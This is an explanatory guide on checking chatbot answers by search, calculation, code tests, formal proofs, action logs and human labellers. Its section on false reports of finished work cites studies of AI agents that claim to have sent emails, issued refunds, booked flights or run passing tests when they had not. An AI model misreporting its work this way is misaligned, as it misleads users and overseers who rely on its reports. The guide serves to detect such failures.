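A search can find nothing because the query used the wrong words, the page is behind a paywall or nobody put the fact online. Searches can miss evidence even under good conditions. Pavlíček and colleagues ran one search per claim over a complete copy of Wikipedia, which contained the evidence for all 128 claims. For 19 of them (15%), the passages that reached the model judge lacked some of the necessary evidence.

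Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 claims, of which 100 are false, and the search misses the support for 15% of the true ones. The search finds no support for the 100 false claims or for 135 of the 900 true ones. If the reviewer marks all 235 as wrong, 57% of them will be false alarms. If the reviewer checks only claims that already look doubtful, and half of those are false, the share of false alarms falls to 13%.

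Failing to find something is stronger evidence of an error when the source should be complete. If a chatbot cites an article in a particular issue of a journal and the journal's own contents list has no such article, the citation is wrong. By contrast, a web search that fails to find a village's bus timetable shows very little.

### From search snippets to whole pages

The earlier standard for automatically checking long answers is the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, or SAFE, from 2024. As Fan and colleagues describe it, a language model splits the answer into claims and writes a Google query for each. It uses the results to write the next query, and after five searches it decides whether the results support the claim.

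SAFE reads only the snippets, the few lines that a search engine shows for each page. These are often enough for facts in an encyclopedia. But Fan and colleagues point out that SAFE can mark a true claim as unsupported when the evidence is in a table or a footnote, and can accept a false one when a snippet is ambiguous. The line about Sweden's 1963 vote is an ambiguous snippet.

In February 2026 Fan and colleagues published HalluHard, a test whose judge opens the sources it finds. For each claim, a language model writes a query and receives five candidate sources. It typically fetches up to two web pages and one PDF in full, then decides whether it has enough evidence or should search again, for up to five rounds. Another program keeps the blocks of text most relevant to the claim, about 1,500 words in all. The judge reads only those blocks, so it can miss a qualification elsewhere in the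 document. If the judge can't decide, a model with its own search tool takes over.

The judge records separately whether the source exists and whether its content supports the claim, and counts the claim as a hallucination if it fails either check. Under the instructions for legal claims, a claim fails if the citation gives the wrong year or the source supports only part of the statement.

The judge therefore measures whether an answer is faithful to its citations, which can differ from whether it is true. A correct statement fails if its citation is botched, or if it appears in another source but not in the one the chatbot named. A reviewer who is counting factual errors should therefore search for the statement again without the citation before calling it wrong. The judge can also miss a false statement, because it is instructed to record "no hallucination" when it can't open a page. For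 a reviewer, such a claim is "not settled".

### How well HalluHard's judge agrees with people

To test the judge, Fan and colleagues had two postgraduate students extract and label the claims in ten answers to research questions. The answers contained just over 120 claims, and the work took around ten hours because the students had to understand the cited papers first. The table shows how often each method agreed with the students' final labels, and its last row shows how often the students agreed with each other.

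| | Does the source exist? | Does it say this? |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 94.0% | 81.8% |
| An OpenAI model with web search | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| HalluHard's judge | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| One student compared with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |

The new judge's lead over SAFE on content amounts to about seven claims. Even if the claims were independent, sampling error means the judge's true agreement could be anywhere from about 82% to 94%. Claims from the same answer tend to be right or wrong together, so the real range is wider. All ten answers came from one subject, so this comparison doesn't show how well the judge does on law or medicine.

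Agreement also depends on the mix of claims. In the main test, without web search, the judge found content failures in 74% of the research claims by GPT-5.2 with thinking enabled and 84% of those by Claude Opus 4.5. If the students' ten answers had similar failure rates, a judge that failed every claim would have agreed with the students about as often as this judge did. A reviewer who runs such a validation should report how many correct claims the judge failed and how many wrong ones it passed.

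The judge cost much less than ten hours of postgraduate time and about a third as much as the OpenAI model with web search. The searches for all ten answers cost about $0.11, not counting the language model.

### What the judge found

HalluHard has 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A language model adds two follow-up questions to each, and the chatbot must cite sources for its factual statements. For the first three subjects, Fan and colleagues sampled up to 1,500 claims for each chatbot in each subject. For programming, they judged 600 whole replies and failed any reply with even one invented package, import or function. The models in the table all came out between August and December 2025.

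| Model | Legal claims | Research claims | Medical claims | Programming replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 77% | 97% | 95% | 71% |
| GPT-5 | 53% | 91% | 93% | 50% |
| GPT-5.2, thinking | 34% | 75% | 74% | 32% |
| GPT-5.2, thinking, with web search | 36% | 53% | 49% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45% | 84% | 86% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with web search | 33% | 30% | 29% | 29% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 84% | 86% | 32% |
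| DeepSeek Reasoner | 56% | 89% | 88% | 75% |
| Kimi K2, thinking | 70% | 94% | 95% | 62% |

The overall averages are 30% for Claude Opus 4.5 with web search and 38% for GPT-5.2 with thinking and web search. These averages combine shares of claims with a share of replies. Without programming, the averages are 31% and 46% of claims, and the gap between the two models grows from 8 to 15 percentage points.

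None of these figures measures the error rate in ordinary chatbot use. Fan and colleagues chose hard subjects, and half of their research questions came from papers with only 5 to 30 citations. Newer models probably do better, just as GPT-5.2 did better than GPT-5.

Once a chatbot can search the web, most of its bad citations lead to real documents that don't say what the chatbot wrote. On the research questions, web search cut the share of Claude Opus 4.5's claims with a faulty reference from 39% to 7%, and the share with content that the source didn't support from 84% to 30%. For GPT-5.2 with thinking, faulty references fell from 28% to 6% and unsupported content from 74% to 52%.

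### Where a search-based check breaks down

You can't tell from a wrong verdict alone whether the search missed the evidence or the judge misread it. In November 2026, Pavlíček and colleagues separated these two causes by checking the same 293 claims twice with the same model. They first gave it small collections that contained little besides the evidence human annotators had used, so almost any search would find that evidence. Then they used the full collections, with 20.8 million passages from Wikipedia and 55 million from archived web pages. In both cases the judge, a small model with 9 billion parameters, read at most eight passages per claim.

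FEVER and FEVER 2.0 are sets of claims written from Wikipedia, and the claims in FEVER 2.0 are deliberately tricky. AVeriTeC contains claims people actually made in public. The table gives the share of correct verdicts after a single search.

| Claims | Small store | Full collection |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER (100 claims) | 81% | 62% |
| FEVER 2.0 (93 claims) | 74% | 57% |
| AVeriTeC (100 claims) | 65% | 36% |

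With the small stores, the judge received the complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The system still got 62 of those 228 claims wrong. In 56 of those errors, the judge had all the evidence, so searching again would not have helped.

One FEVER claim states that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The judge received a sentence saying that the holiday honours those contributions, and it concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was false, but it entered "supported" as its verdict. A safety rule then changed the verdict to "not enough information" because no passage supported the claim. From the final verdict alone, the error would have looked like a search failure.

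Among the claims that annotators had marked true or false, 33 ended as "not enough information" although the judge had the complete evidence. The judge itself gave that verdict in 15 of these cases, and in the other 18 Pavlíček and colleagues found that a rule had overturned its verdict. One rule required evidence of who said what whenever a claim contained a reporting verb. It was triggered by "35% of revenue goes to states" because it misclassified "states" as a verb. The judge's own "not enough information" verdicts were more defensible. For example, it did not conclude that a film isn't horror from a passage that calls it science fiction. This was arguably more accurate than the annotators' label, since a film can be both.

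Finding the evidence became difficult with the full collections. On AVeriTeC, the number of false claims that the system correctly refuted fell from 42 to 20 out of 66. Search explains only part of this drop, because the small stores contained the annotators' written answers, while the full collection contained raw web pages. The archive also lacked at least one cited page for 60 of the 99 claims that cited any. But the system did just as badly on the other 39 claims, where the archive was complete. Correct verdicts on those fell from 26 to 13, and the judge received all the cited pages for only six of the 39.

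The Wikipedia claims show a different weakness. Where annotators had found evidence, the system made 27 errors with either store. The drop came from the 65 claims marked "not enough information", where the number of matching verdicts fell from 49 to 14. The full Wikipedia has pages on the subjects of these claims, and the judge gave a firm verdict on 48 of the 65. Pavlíček and colleagues did not check whether those verdicts were justified, so some may be correct and the labels out of date. Still, a reviewer should be suspicious of a firm verdict based on pages about the right subject, and should check which sentence supports the verdict.

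More elaborate searching recovered little of the loss. An agent that chose its own searches used eight to eleven model calls per claim instead of about one. It scored 4 points higher on FEVER, 5 lower on FEVER 2.0 and 6 higher on AVeriTeC, but chance could explain each difference. On 714 further Wikipedia claims it scored 1.5 points lower. Noise is one problem with such comparisons. When the single search was run again, the judge received an identical request for 292 of the 293 claims, yet it changed its verdict on 32.

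When ten models read the same passages, all ten gave no true-or-false verdict on some claims that annotators had marked true or false. The share of these claims left undecided ranged from 8% for the most decisive model to 38% for the least. Eight of the ten also sometimes gave a verdict that contradicted their own reading of the passages. A stronger model would presumably make fewer of these mistakes, but reviewers who use an automatic checker should still keep the passages it read, its reasoning and its verdict before any rule changed it, as Pavlíček and colleagues recommend. A person can then see in a minute or two which step failed.

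### When to stop searching

A doubtful verdict is not always a reason to search again, because another search may have no chance of helping. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stop or Clarify?*, turn this into a rule. Their program computes

*a* = *u* + *g* − *c*

where *u* is the risk of accepting the present verdict, *g* is the estimated benefit of another search and *c* is its cost. It searches again if *a* is above a fixed threshold and some of its search allowance remains. The estimate of *u* draws on the verifier's confidence, on how much of the claim the evidence covers and on signs of conflict. For *g*, the program looks up similar earlier cases in which it searched again and averages how much the evidence and the confidence improved. That average is already net of the cost, so the formula charges for the search twice, which has the same effect as a stricter threshold.

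The program gets no feedback on whether its verdicts were right, so it counts a search as a success even if the search only makes a wrong verdict look better. Even so, Dong and colleagues report higher average accuracy than rival methods on three sets of claims, with one or two extra searches allowed. On the smallest set, 300 scientific claims, the improvement could be due to chance. Before writing another query, a human reviewer can apply the same idea without the arithmetic by naming the missing fact that would change the verdict. If there is no such fact, or no source is likely to contain it, the reviewer should stop searching.

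### Scoring a verdict of "uncertain"

A checker that may answer "uncertain" needs more than one score. In the test of 95 claims described earlier, Yang's system gave 87 correct verdicts and two wrong ones and left six claims uncertain. Three figures describe this result:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard accuracy | Correct verdicts ÷ all claims | 87/95 = 91.6% |
| Selective accuracy | Correct verdicts ÷ claims answered | 87/89 = 97.8% |
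| Coverage | Claims answered ÷ all claims | 89/95 = 93.7% |

Standard accuracy counts "uncertain" as a failure, which encourages guessing. Selective accuracy excludes claims marked "uncertain", so a checker can raise its score by answering only easy claims. Any report should therefore include both selective accuracy and coverage.

Yang also uses the Brier score, which penalises misplaced confidence. The checker's verdict and confidence imply a probability that the claim is true. The score is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome (1 for a true claim, 0 for a false one), averaged over all claims, so lower is better. An "uncertain" verdict counts as a probability of 0.5 and always scores 0.25. A verdict given with 95% confidence scores about 0.90 if it is wrong and almost 0 if it is right.

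By this measure the system did worse than the same model with plain web search, at 0.0385 against 0.0213. Nearly all of the difference comes from the six uncertain claims, which add 6 × 0.25 / 95, or about 0.016. The model with plain web search had to answer every claim and made only two mistakes, so it must have got at least four of those six right. On this set, marking claims as uncertain reduced coverage somewhat and prevented few errors, if any.

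Yang defends the six uncertain verdicts by noting that five of them rested on ordinary web pages, news or forums. But so did most of the claims in the test, so this is weak evidence that the system was cautious in the right places. It is more useful to know that three of the six claims were true and three were false, so an "uncertain" verdict did not simply mean "false".

When some claims remain unsettled, it is best to report the error rate as a range. If a reviewer finds 70 claims right and 12 wrong, and can't settle another 18, the error rate among the 100 claims is between 12% and 30%. Dropping the unsettled claims gives 12 out of 82, or 15%, but this assumes they are wrong as often as the others, and claims that are hard to check may well be wrong more often.

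### Which date counts

The reviewer usually reads the log weeks or months after the conversation, and the facts may have changed in between. The reviewer should therefore judge a claim by the facts as of its *reference date*, which is the date of the chatbot's reply unless the user asked about another time, as in "who was prime minister in 2019".

Suppose a chatbot says on 3 March that a museum is free, the museum introduces an entry fee on 1 April, and a reviewer checks its website in May. The page contradicts the claim, but the claim was right when the chatbot made it. An archived copy of the page from February would support this, and a second copy from late March would make it nearly certain. If the fee had started in February, the claim would be wrong even if the chatbot's training data ended before then, because the user would still have been misinformed. The outdated training data would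 be worth recording as the cause of the error.

A source published long after an event can still settle what happened, as a 2026 history can for an event in 1967. Statistics are harder because agencies revise them. A chatbot that quotes the official growth figure current on the day of its reply has reported that figure correctly, even if a later revision shows that the economy grew more slowly. The reviewer's note should specify whether the claim is about the published figure or about how much the economy actually grew.

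Model judges also have a reference date, the point at which their training data ended. The judge that faulted ChatGPT over Swedish parental leave apparently applied a rule that had lapsed in 2006. Real recent events can also be mistaken for inventions. *We Called a Real Release a Hallucination* (Churchill, 2026) describes a small firm whose news filter picked up an August 2026 announcement by the AI company Anthropic. The announcement concerned a standard for AI agents that operate laboratory equipment, and it mentioned cutting the time to re-lock a quantum computer's laser from 150 seconds to 6. The firm's triage flagged the item as a probable hallucination because the details seemed too odd, but opening one page showed that the announcement was real. A reviewer should therefore look up any recent event that a judge calls invented.

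### Copies and disputes

If five websites give the same year but four of them took it from the fifth, they count as one source. The reviewer should check whether pages share an origin by following their references back or by looking for shared wording and mistakes. Pages published after the conversation need particular care because a chatbot, perhaps the one under review, may have written their text. An older document, or an institution that keeps its own records, is a better second source than another website.

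A citation that a chatbot repeats within a conversation also counts only once. In HalluHard's research questions, between 4% and 20% of a chatbot's incorrect references from the first turn reappeared in later turns, depending on the model. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the chatbot building on its earlier mistakes.

Tracing a story to its origin can also settle a claim that no other source addresses. Some of the false claims in AVeriTeC came from satirical or fabricated news sites. The judge in the study by Pavlíček and colleagues had evidence of this but did not label the claims false, because no passage contradicted them. Human annotators treated the origin as sufficient evidence, which was right provided that nobody had reported the event independently.

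Good sources sometimes disagree. Most reference works name the Nile as the world's longest river, but some researchers have measured the Amazon as longer, partly because it is hard to say where either river begins. If a chatbot answers "the Nile", the verdict depends on how the checker defined an error beforehand. The answer is right if the checker wrote "Wrong if standard reference works name another river", but it may have to stay unsettled if the test was the rivers' true lengths. If the chatbot adds that all geographers agree, that separate claim is wrong.

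Disputed claims should go to a person, because automatic checkers handle them badly. AVeriTeC has a separate label for claims with conflicting or selectively chosen evidence. The single-search system in the study by Pavlíček and colleagues recognised none of the six claims with this label when using the small stores, and one when using the full collection. Six claims are too few to support a conclusion, but larger comparisons have had similar results. In a 2025 competition on AVeriTeC, no system scored above 0.1 out of 1 on the claims with conflicting or insufficient evidence.

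### Documents the reviewer cannot see

A user uploads an employment contract and asks how much notice they must give. The chatbot answers "two months". The log contains the reply but not the contract. A web search will find the statutory notice period and many standard contracts, but none of these shows what the user's contract says, so the verdict is "not settled".

An automatic judge is more likely to raise a false alarm here. Fan and colleagues had this problem with code. If a function is defined earlier in the conversation, a web search for its name finds nothing, and a judge that is given only the one line of code flags the function as invented. They therefore gave the judge the entire reply. It is safer for a reviewer to read the whole conversation, because the user may have pasted the function in an earlier message.

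Sometimes the log contains enough information to check the answer further. The chatbot may have quoted the notice clause in an earlier turn, and if the quoted period is three months, at least one of its two statements is wrong. If the user uploaded a public document, such as a government report, the reviewer can check the answer against another copy of the same edition.

The reviewer also has to distinguish claims about a document's contents from claims about the world. Suppose a user's report gives France's population as 80 million. The chatbot is right if it says that the report gives this figure, but wrong if it says that France has 80 million people. A search engine can only help check the claim about France.

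## Checking with tools: running code, calculating and reading system records

A check with a tool usually gives a firmer answer than a search does, but the answer covers only what the tool tested.

| Tool | Suspected error | Check | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | "A price that falls 20% and then rises 20% is back where it started" | 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96, so the price ends 4% lower | Whether this is the sum the user needed |
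| Algebra system | "(x² − 1)/(x − 1) equals x + 1 for every x" | Simplify the left side, then put in x = 1 | Whether the formula fits the user's problem |
| Running code | "This function splits any bill exactly" | Split £10 between three people and add up the shares | Inputs nobody tried |
| Package registry and installed package | "Load the file with `pandas.read_jsonl`" | Install the version of pandas current at the time and call the function | Whether a function that exists does what the chatbot said |
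| Proof checker | "This proof shows that the account can't go below zero" | Run the checker, then compare the formal statement with the question | Whether the program behaves like the formal model |
| Database query | "I've refunded $245 to your card" | Look for a $245 refund on that order, dated before the reply | Whether the bank paid it out |
| Action log and resulting state | "I've emailed Priya the handbook" | Find the send command, then open the sent message and its attachment | Whether Priya received it |

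### Sums, formulas and package names

A calculator can confirm a chatbot's arithmetic even when the chatbot has calculated the wrong thing. If a user mentions a £900 mortgage fee and the chatbot leaves it out, redoing the chatbot's sum gives the same wrong total. The reviewer should therefore set up the calculation from the user's message before reading the chatbot's working.

An algebra system can also appear to confirm a claim that is false for some values. SymPy, a free one, simplifies (x² − 1)/(x − 1) to x + 1, but the table's claim that they are equal "for every x" is wrong, because at x = 1 the original expression is 0/0, which has no value. Trying a few awkward values, such as zero, one and a negative number, catches many errors of this kind.

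For code, Fan and colleagues give examples of invented names that a reviewer can check in a minute. One is a command to install `pandas-pro`, a package that doesn't exist. A reviewer can confirm this by searching PyPI, the public registry of Python packages. Another is the call `json.loads(s, ignore_comments=True)`, where the function is real but the option is made up. Running the call is safer than reading the function's list of arguments. That list ends with a catch-all for extra options, so the invented option looks acceptable, but Python raises an error when the call runs.

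The date of the reply matters here too. Pandas, a library for working with tables, dropped its `DataFrame.append` function in version 2.0, in April 2023. An answer that used it in 2022 was right, though the code fails on a current installation. A wrong answer can also look right later, because somebody may register a package name that the chatbot invented, sometimes to spread malicious code. The registry lists release dates, so the reviewer can see whether the package existed when the chatbot recommended it.

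### Code that passes its tests

In this invented example, a user asks for a Python function that splits a restaurant bill between friends. The shares must be in whole pence, be as even as possible, and add up to the bill. The user includes three tests. The chatbot replies with the function below and says that it passes all three tests and works for any bill. The user doesn't reply.

```python
def split_bill(total, people):
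    return [total // people] * people
```

The `//` sign divides and throws away the remainder. The reviewer runs the user's tests and adds a fourth.

| Test | Bill | Friends | Shares returned | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's first | 3,000p | 3 | 1,000, 1,000, 1,000 | Pass |
| User's second | 900p | 2 | 450, 450 | Pass |
| User's third | 500p | 1 | 500 | Pass |
| Reviewer's | 1,000p | 3 | 333, 333, 333 | Fail: the shares add up to 999p |

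The three given tests all use bills that divide evenly, so none of them could reveal the missing penny. The reviewer found a fourth test by rereading the request for a condition the first three didn't cover. The chatbot was right that the function passes the three tests but wrong that it works for any bill.

The fourth test should require only what the user asked for, which is three shares that add up to 1,000p and differ by at most a penny. If it required 334, 333 and 333 in that order, it would fail a correct function that returns 333, 333 and 334. Before recording the error, the reviewer should also run the test on a version that hands out the leftover pennies one by one. If that version fails too, the fault is probably in the test. The user didn't say what should happen with zero friends, so the correct behaviour in that case is undecided.

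Professional programmers' tests have gaps like this. *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes a change to Django, a toolkit for building websites. The change affects a function that makes text safe to display, and it requires a matching change to a second function, which turns web addresses into links. The developers' tests check only the first function, so a fix that doesn't change the second still passes.

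*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often incomplete fixes pass the tests meant to catch them. It used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding tasks from open-source Python projects. A model gets the description of a problem and has to change the code, and it succeeds if the new code passes tests the model hasn't seen. Claude Opus 4.8 passed on 85.0% of the tasks. Model auditors then searched for inputs on which its code behaved differently from the developers' fix. They found none on 58.2% of the tasks, so they found a difference in nearly a third of the passing solutions (26.8 of the 85.0 percentage points). Some of these solutions may still be correct, because a request often allows more than one behaviour and the auditors treated the developers' fix as the standard.

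### Tests that reject correct work

A correct solution can fail the developers' tests in SWE-bench, and passing them doesn't prove a solution correct. *SWE-ABS* (2026), a project to strengthen these tests, addresses the second problem but starts from the assumption that a correct solution must pass.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. OpenAI chose these 138 because its model o3 hadn't solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of the audited tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests accepted only one way of writing the solution. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention.

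In one task, the model must make a diagram tool use the type information in Python code. The tests load a function called `get_annotation`, but the description never mentions that name, so a model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before the first test runs. Another task comes from a code change that fixed three faults in one function. The description covers only one, so models often fixed that fault and failed the tests for the other two.

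The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set, because OpenAI picked tasks that a model had trouble with. But it amounts to 82 tasks, so at least 16% of the 500 are flawed. OpenAI also found that the models it tested had been trained on some of the problems or solutions. In February 2026 it stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. A later OpenAI audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken too, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

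Stricter tests can catch more wrong solutions, but they can also reject correct ones. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the strengthened tests from *SWE-ABS* rejected 2,184 (20%) of 11,041 solutions that had passed before. But the researchers first had to revise or remove new tests in 53 of the 500 tasks because those tests depended on details of the developers' solution. *Longtail-SWE* (2026) describes three solutions by Claude Opus 5.5 that met the stated requirement but failed a test that expected an incidental choice from the reference solution. They passed after the researchers repaired the test.

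A reviewer who sees a failed test should find the line that failed and check whether the user's request requires what that line tests. If it doesn't, the failure isn't evidence of an error.

### A machine unlike the user's

Code can also pass or fail a test because of the computer it runs on. OpenAI lists the operating system and the Python version among the things that could make correct code fail tests in the original SWE-bench.

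Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, describes a personal assistant system that its developers tested on Linux but ran on a Mac. One script relied on `timeout`, a Linux command that stops a program after a set time and isn't included on a standard Mac. The script reported that tools were unavailable when the real problwas the missing command. If a Mac user asks how to limit a backup to one minute and the chatbot suggests `timeout 60 ./backup.sh`, a reviewer who tests the command on Linux will see it work, even though it fails on the user's machine.

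The reviewer should take the operating system and software versions from the conversation and record them with the verdict. If the user never gave them and the result depends on them, the reviewer can report that the code works on, say, Linux with Python 3.12, and leave open whether it works on the user's machine.

### Proofs of the wrong statement

A proof checker such as Lean verifies every step of a formal proof. If it accepts the proof, the conclusion follows from the stated assumptions. A person has to decide whether the conclusion answers the user's question.

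Suppose a user asks whether a withdrawal can push the balance in their Python program below zero. The chatbot says it can't, and supplies a Lean proof that *b* − *w* is at least zero for all natural numbers *b* and *w*. The proof is valid, and Lean accepts it, because subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. But the chatbot's answer is wrong, because 3 − 5 is −2 in Python and a customer with £3 can withdraw £5.

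To check a Lean proof from the chatbot, the reviewer first runs it in Lean and looks for `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof, and for any assumptions the chatbot added. The reviewer then restates the formal statement in plain words, without looking at the chatbot's explanation, and compares it with what the user asked.

That comparison causes most of the difficulty. Ma and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 use three proof systems to write formal statements of what a solution should do. On average, only 56% of the statements passed an audit by other models, and the most common fault was leaving out part of the required behaviour. The model solved no more tasks when it checked its code against its own statement than when it had no statement. When it was given a correct statement, it solved about 95% of tasks instead of 85%.

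Ma and colleagues also point out that a proof can't guarantee that the formal version of a program matches the Python code people run, or that the assumptions about the surrounding code hold. They addressed both problems with many test inputs and with model auditors. So even a formally verified program can depend partly on ordinary testing.

### False reports of finished work

Many chatbots now act as agents, using tools to edit files, send messages or change records, and then reporting what they did. OpenAI's tests show why a reviewer should check those reports.

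OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) tested models on coding tasks with an obstacle they couldn't remove, such as missing network access. A response counted as deceptive if it misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions. The older model o3 responded deceptively 47% of the time, and gpt-5-thinking 17% of the time. When the task needed web browsing and the browsing tools were broken, the rates were 61% and 11%.

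OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) compared two newer models on tasks of this kind. The test counts misleading final reports, including false claims to have completed an action or verified a result. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol misreported its work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. On a slightly updated version of the test later that month, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was nearly eight times that of GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model in the Astra family. These ratios show clear progress but not how common the problem still is, since a fourfold fall could be from 40% to 10% or from 4% to 1%.

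These figures don't show how often false reports occur in ordinary use, because OpenAI chose tasks that would provoke them. In the 2026 tests, it also left out the standard instructions that its products use to prevent them. Separately, OpenAI used a monitor to check models' reasoning in conversations representative of real traffic. The monitor flagged about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives 1.6% for GPT-5.2 Thinking.

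Those percentages include invented facts and overconfident answers, so false reports about actions are only part of them. But they are shares of all responses, many of which involve no action, so the rate could be higher among replies that do report one. Even if it were 1%, an assistant that gave 10,000 such replies a day would make 100 false reports.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared agents' closing messages with the database after 9,876 simulated customer-service tasks. In one example, the agent tells a customer that it has updated a reservation and refunded $686, but the database contains no such change. Agents claimed success in 45% of failed airline tasks and 47% of failed retail tasks. These false claims occurred in about one in ten of all airline and retail tasks. Agents claimed success in 3% of failed telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could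 check the result. Agents may make fewer false claims when someone else can check, though the telecom tasks also differed in other ways.

### Comparing the message, the log and the result

To check a chatbot's claim about an action, the reviewer needs its message, the log of its tool calls and the state of the system afterwards. The log shows what the chatbot attempted, and the state shows what changed.

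When a chatbot says "I ran the tests and they all pass", the reviewer finds the test command in the log and checks that it ran after the last change to the code, because a chatbot can run the tests, edit the code again and report the earlier result. The reviewer also checks that the output shows how many tests ran, because before version 3.12, Python's built-in test runner printed "OK" even if it found no tests. Finally, the reviewer runs the tests again on the saved code.

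For an email, the reviewer checks that the send command exists and reads its details. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that mentioned an attached handbook in its email but included no attachment in the send command.

The log and the state don't always agree. For the claim "I sent the email", the main combinations lead to these verdicts:

| Log | Sent folder | Verdict |
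|---|---|---|
| Successful send command | Message present | Right |
| Successful send command | No message | Not settled until the mail server's records show whether it went out |
| Complete, with no send command | Message present | Wrong: somebody else sent it |
| Complete, with no send command | No message | Wrong |
| Incomplete | Message present | Probably right, if the time and sender fit |
| Incomplete | No message | Not settled |

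The third row depends on what the reviewer wants to know. *SCOUT* (2026), a safety system for agents that operate computers, instructs its checking agent to count a task as successful if the final state meets the requirement, no matter who brought it about. That is a sensible way to judge whether the user got what they needed. But if the user gave up waiting and sent the email themselves, the chatbot's claim to have sent it is still false.

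The reviewer should check the file or order as it was when the chatbot responded, using the version history or a dated backup where one exists, because the user may have edited the file or cancelled the order since.

### Why the log alone can mislead

A log usually records that a program accepted a command, but the command may not have had the intended effect. A mail program may accept a message that later bounces, and an agent may edit a file in a way that has no effect. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of complaints about such agents, paraphrases a user's report of an agent that claimed to have updated 15 files. In one of them, it had written a function that the program never used. A reviewer who counted edits in the log could easily have accepted the agent's claim. False accounts of the agent's own actions made up 10.3% of the reports in the study, but these came from users who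 had noticed something wrong, so the figure doesn't show how often agents give false accounts.

One completed action can make another look completed. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks* also describes an agent that told a user it had booked two flights and put them in the calendar. The entries existed and included a reservation number and the word "confirmed", but the agent had never verified the booking. The entries prove only that the agent wrote them, so the reviewer has to check the booking with the airline.

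Some logs are wrong because the program that writes them is faulty. In the system Wu studied, a weekly job recorded that its language model call had succeeded even when it had failed, because the program wrote the same value every time. A backup in the same system failed for 60 days. The operating system blocked the tools used to investigate it, so they returned nothing, and the investigators' software recorded the empty results as normal. An empty result should count as evidence only if the reviewer knows that the tool had the access it needed.

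Asking a model to judge the log doesn't solve this. Advani had five models read the records of the customer-service tasks and judge whether the agent had finished the job. Given one false success and one real success, the best set-up would pick out the false one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Giving the judges the full task description didn't help. They also tended to rate an honest "I'm unable to do that" as a worse failure than a confident false report. In a second set of tasks, where three judges saw only the list of tool calls, the best score was 54%. These were older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer ones may read logs better. But the judges couldn't query the database, which would have shown whether the job was done.

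If a task required a change and the agent's complete log contains only commands that read data, the agent can't have made the change. Agents in that second set of tasks often looked up a user's payments or songs several times, changed nothing and reported success.

### When every check passes

Wu's study shows how much a large set of automatic checks can miss. The system Wu studied ran about 40 scheduled jobs, such as news digests and summaries of notes, and sent the results to its owner. It had 4,286 tests of its code and 827 governance checks, which test whether the system follows its own rules and settings. Over eight weeks in 2026, Wu documented 22 incidents in which something went wrong without a useful warning. The tests and checks kept passing during most of them. A person reading the output as an ordinary user discovered roughly 70% of the incidents.

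In one incident, a fault put error messages among the notes that a language model was summarising. The model turned them into an analysis of a nonexistent crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the system sent the analysis to the owner as a normal digest. No test failed, because none covered the path by which the error messages reached the model.

The study covers one system with an unusually attentive owner. Wu included only failures that the automatic checks had missed at first, so the study can't show that people find more faults than tests do. It does show that a wrong answer can reach the user even when thousands of tests pass. In a review of 15 of the incidents, Wu found that the checks in place beforehand would not have fully caught any of them, while the checks added afterwards would block 13 from happening again. A reviewer's tests will probably also catch old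 mistakes when they return but miss new ones until somebody reads the answer.

The checks themselves can be broken. For months, 67 of Wu's governance checks ran an empty piece of code and passed every time. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), a study of how well agents report their own progress, judged success from stored records and had to rebuild its checking environment three times after finding defects.

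Wu discovered the 67 empty checks by breaking something on purpose and noticing that the new check meant to catch it still passed. A reviewer can try the same thing before relying on a check, by running the fourth restaurant bill test on a function known to lose a penny, or by using a database query to search for a refund known to exist. If the test passes the bad function or the query misses the refund, the reviewer has to fix the check before using it to judge the chatbot.

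## Getting labels from people

Some questions about a chatbot's answer need a person's judgement, even with a good search engine or test. In an invented example, a user writes that their 74-year-old father has felt dizzy since he started new blood pressure tablets. The chatbot suggests that he drink more water and mention the dizziness at his next appointment. The user replies "ok, will do". A checker can use a reference work to confirm that such tablets can cause dizziness, but needs medical training to judge whether the chatbot should have told the father to ring a doctor sooner.

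People also have to judge whether a reply met the request and whether its tone is right, such as whether a condolence note sounds cold. They are the last resort for claims that other checks could not settle, for instance because good sources conflict. For plain facts, a model with a search tool may do slightly better than people, as it did in the test by Findeis and colleagues.

### Who can label

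| Labeller | Can judge | Judges poorly | Cost and usual delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist, such as a doctor or lawyer | Whether advice meets professional standards | What the user meant, and questions outside the specialist's own field | Up to hundreds of dollars an hour; days or weeks |
| Trained reviewer | Whether the reply met the request, and claims that come with the relevant document | Professional judgement | Wages and training; hours or days |
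| Crowd worker hired online | How ordinary readers take a reply, and short, narrow questions | Anything that needs long research or special knowledge | Cents to a few dollars a label; hours |
| The user, asked later | What they meant and what happened next | Whether a fact they had to ask for was right | Little money, but many won't answer; days |

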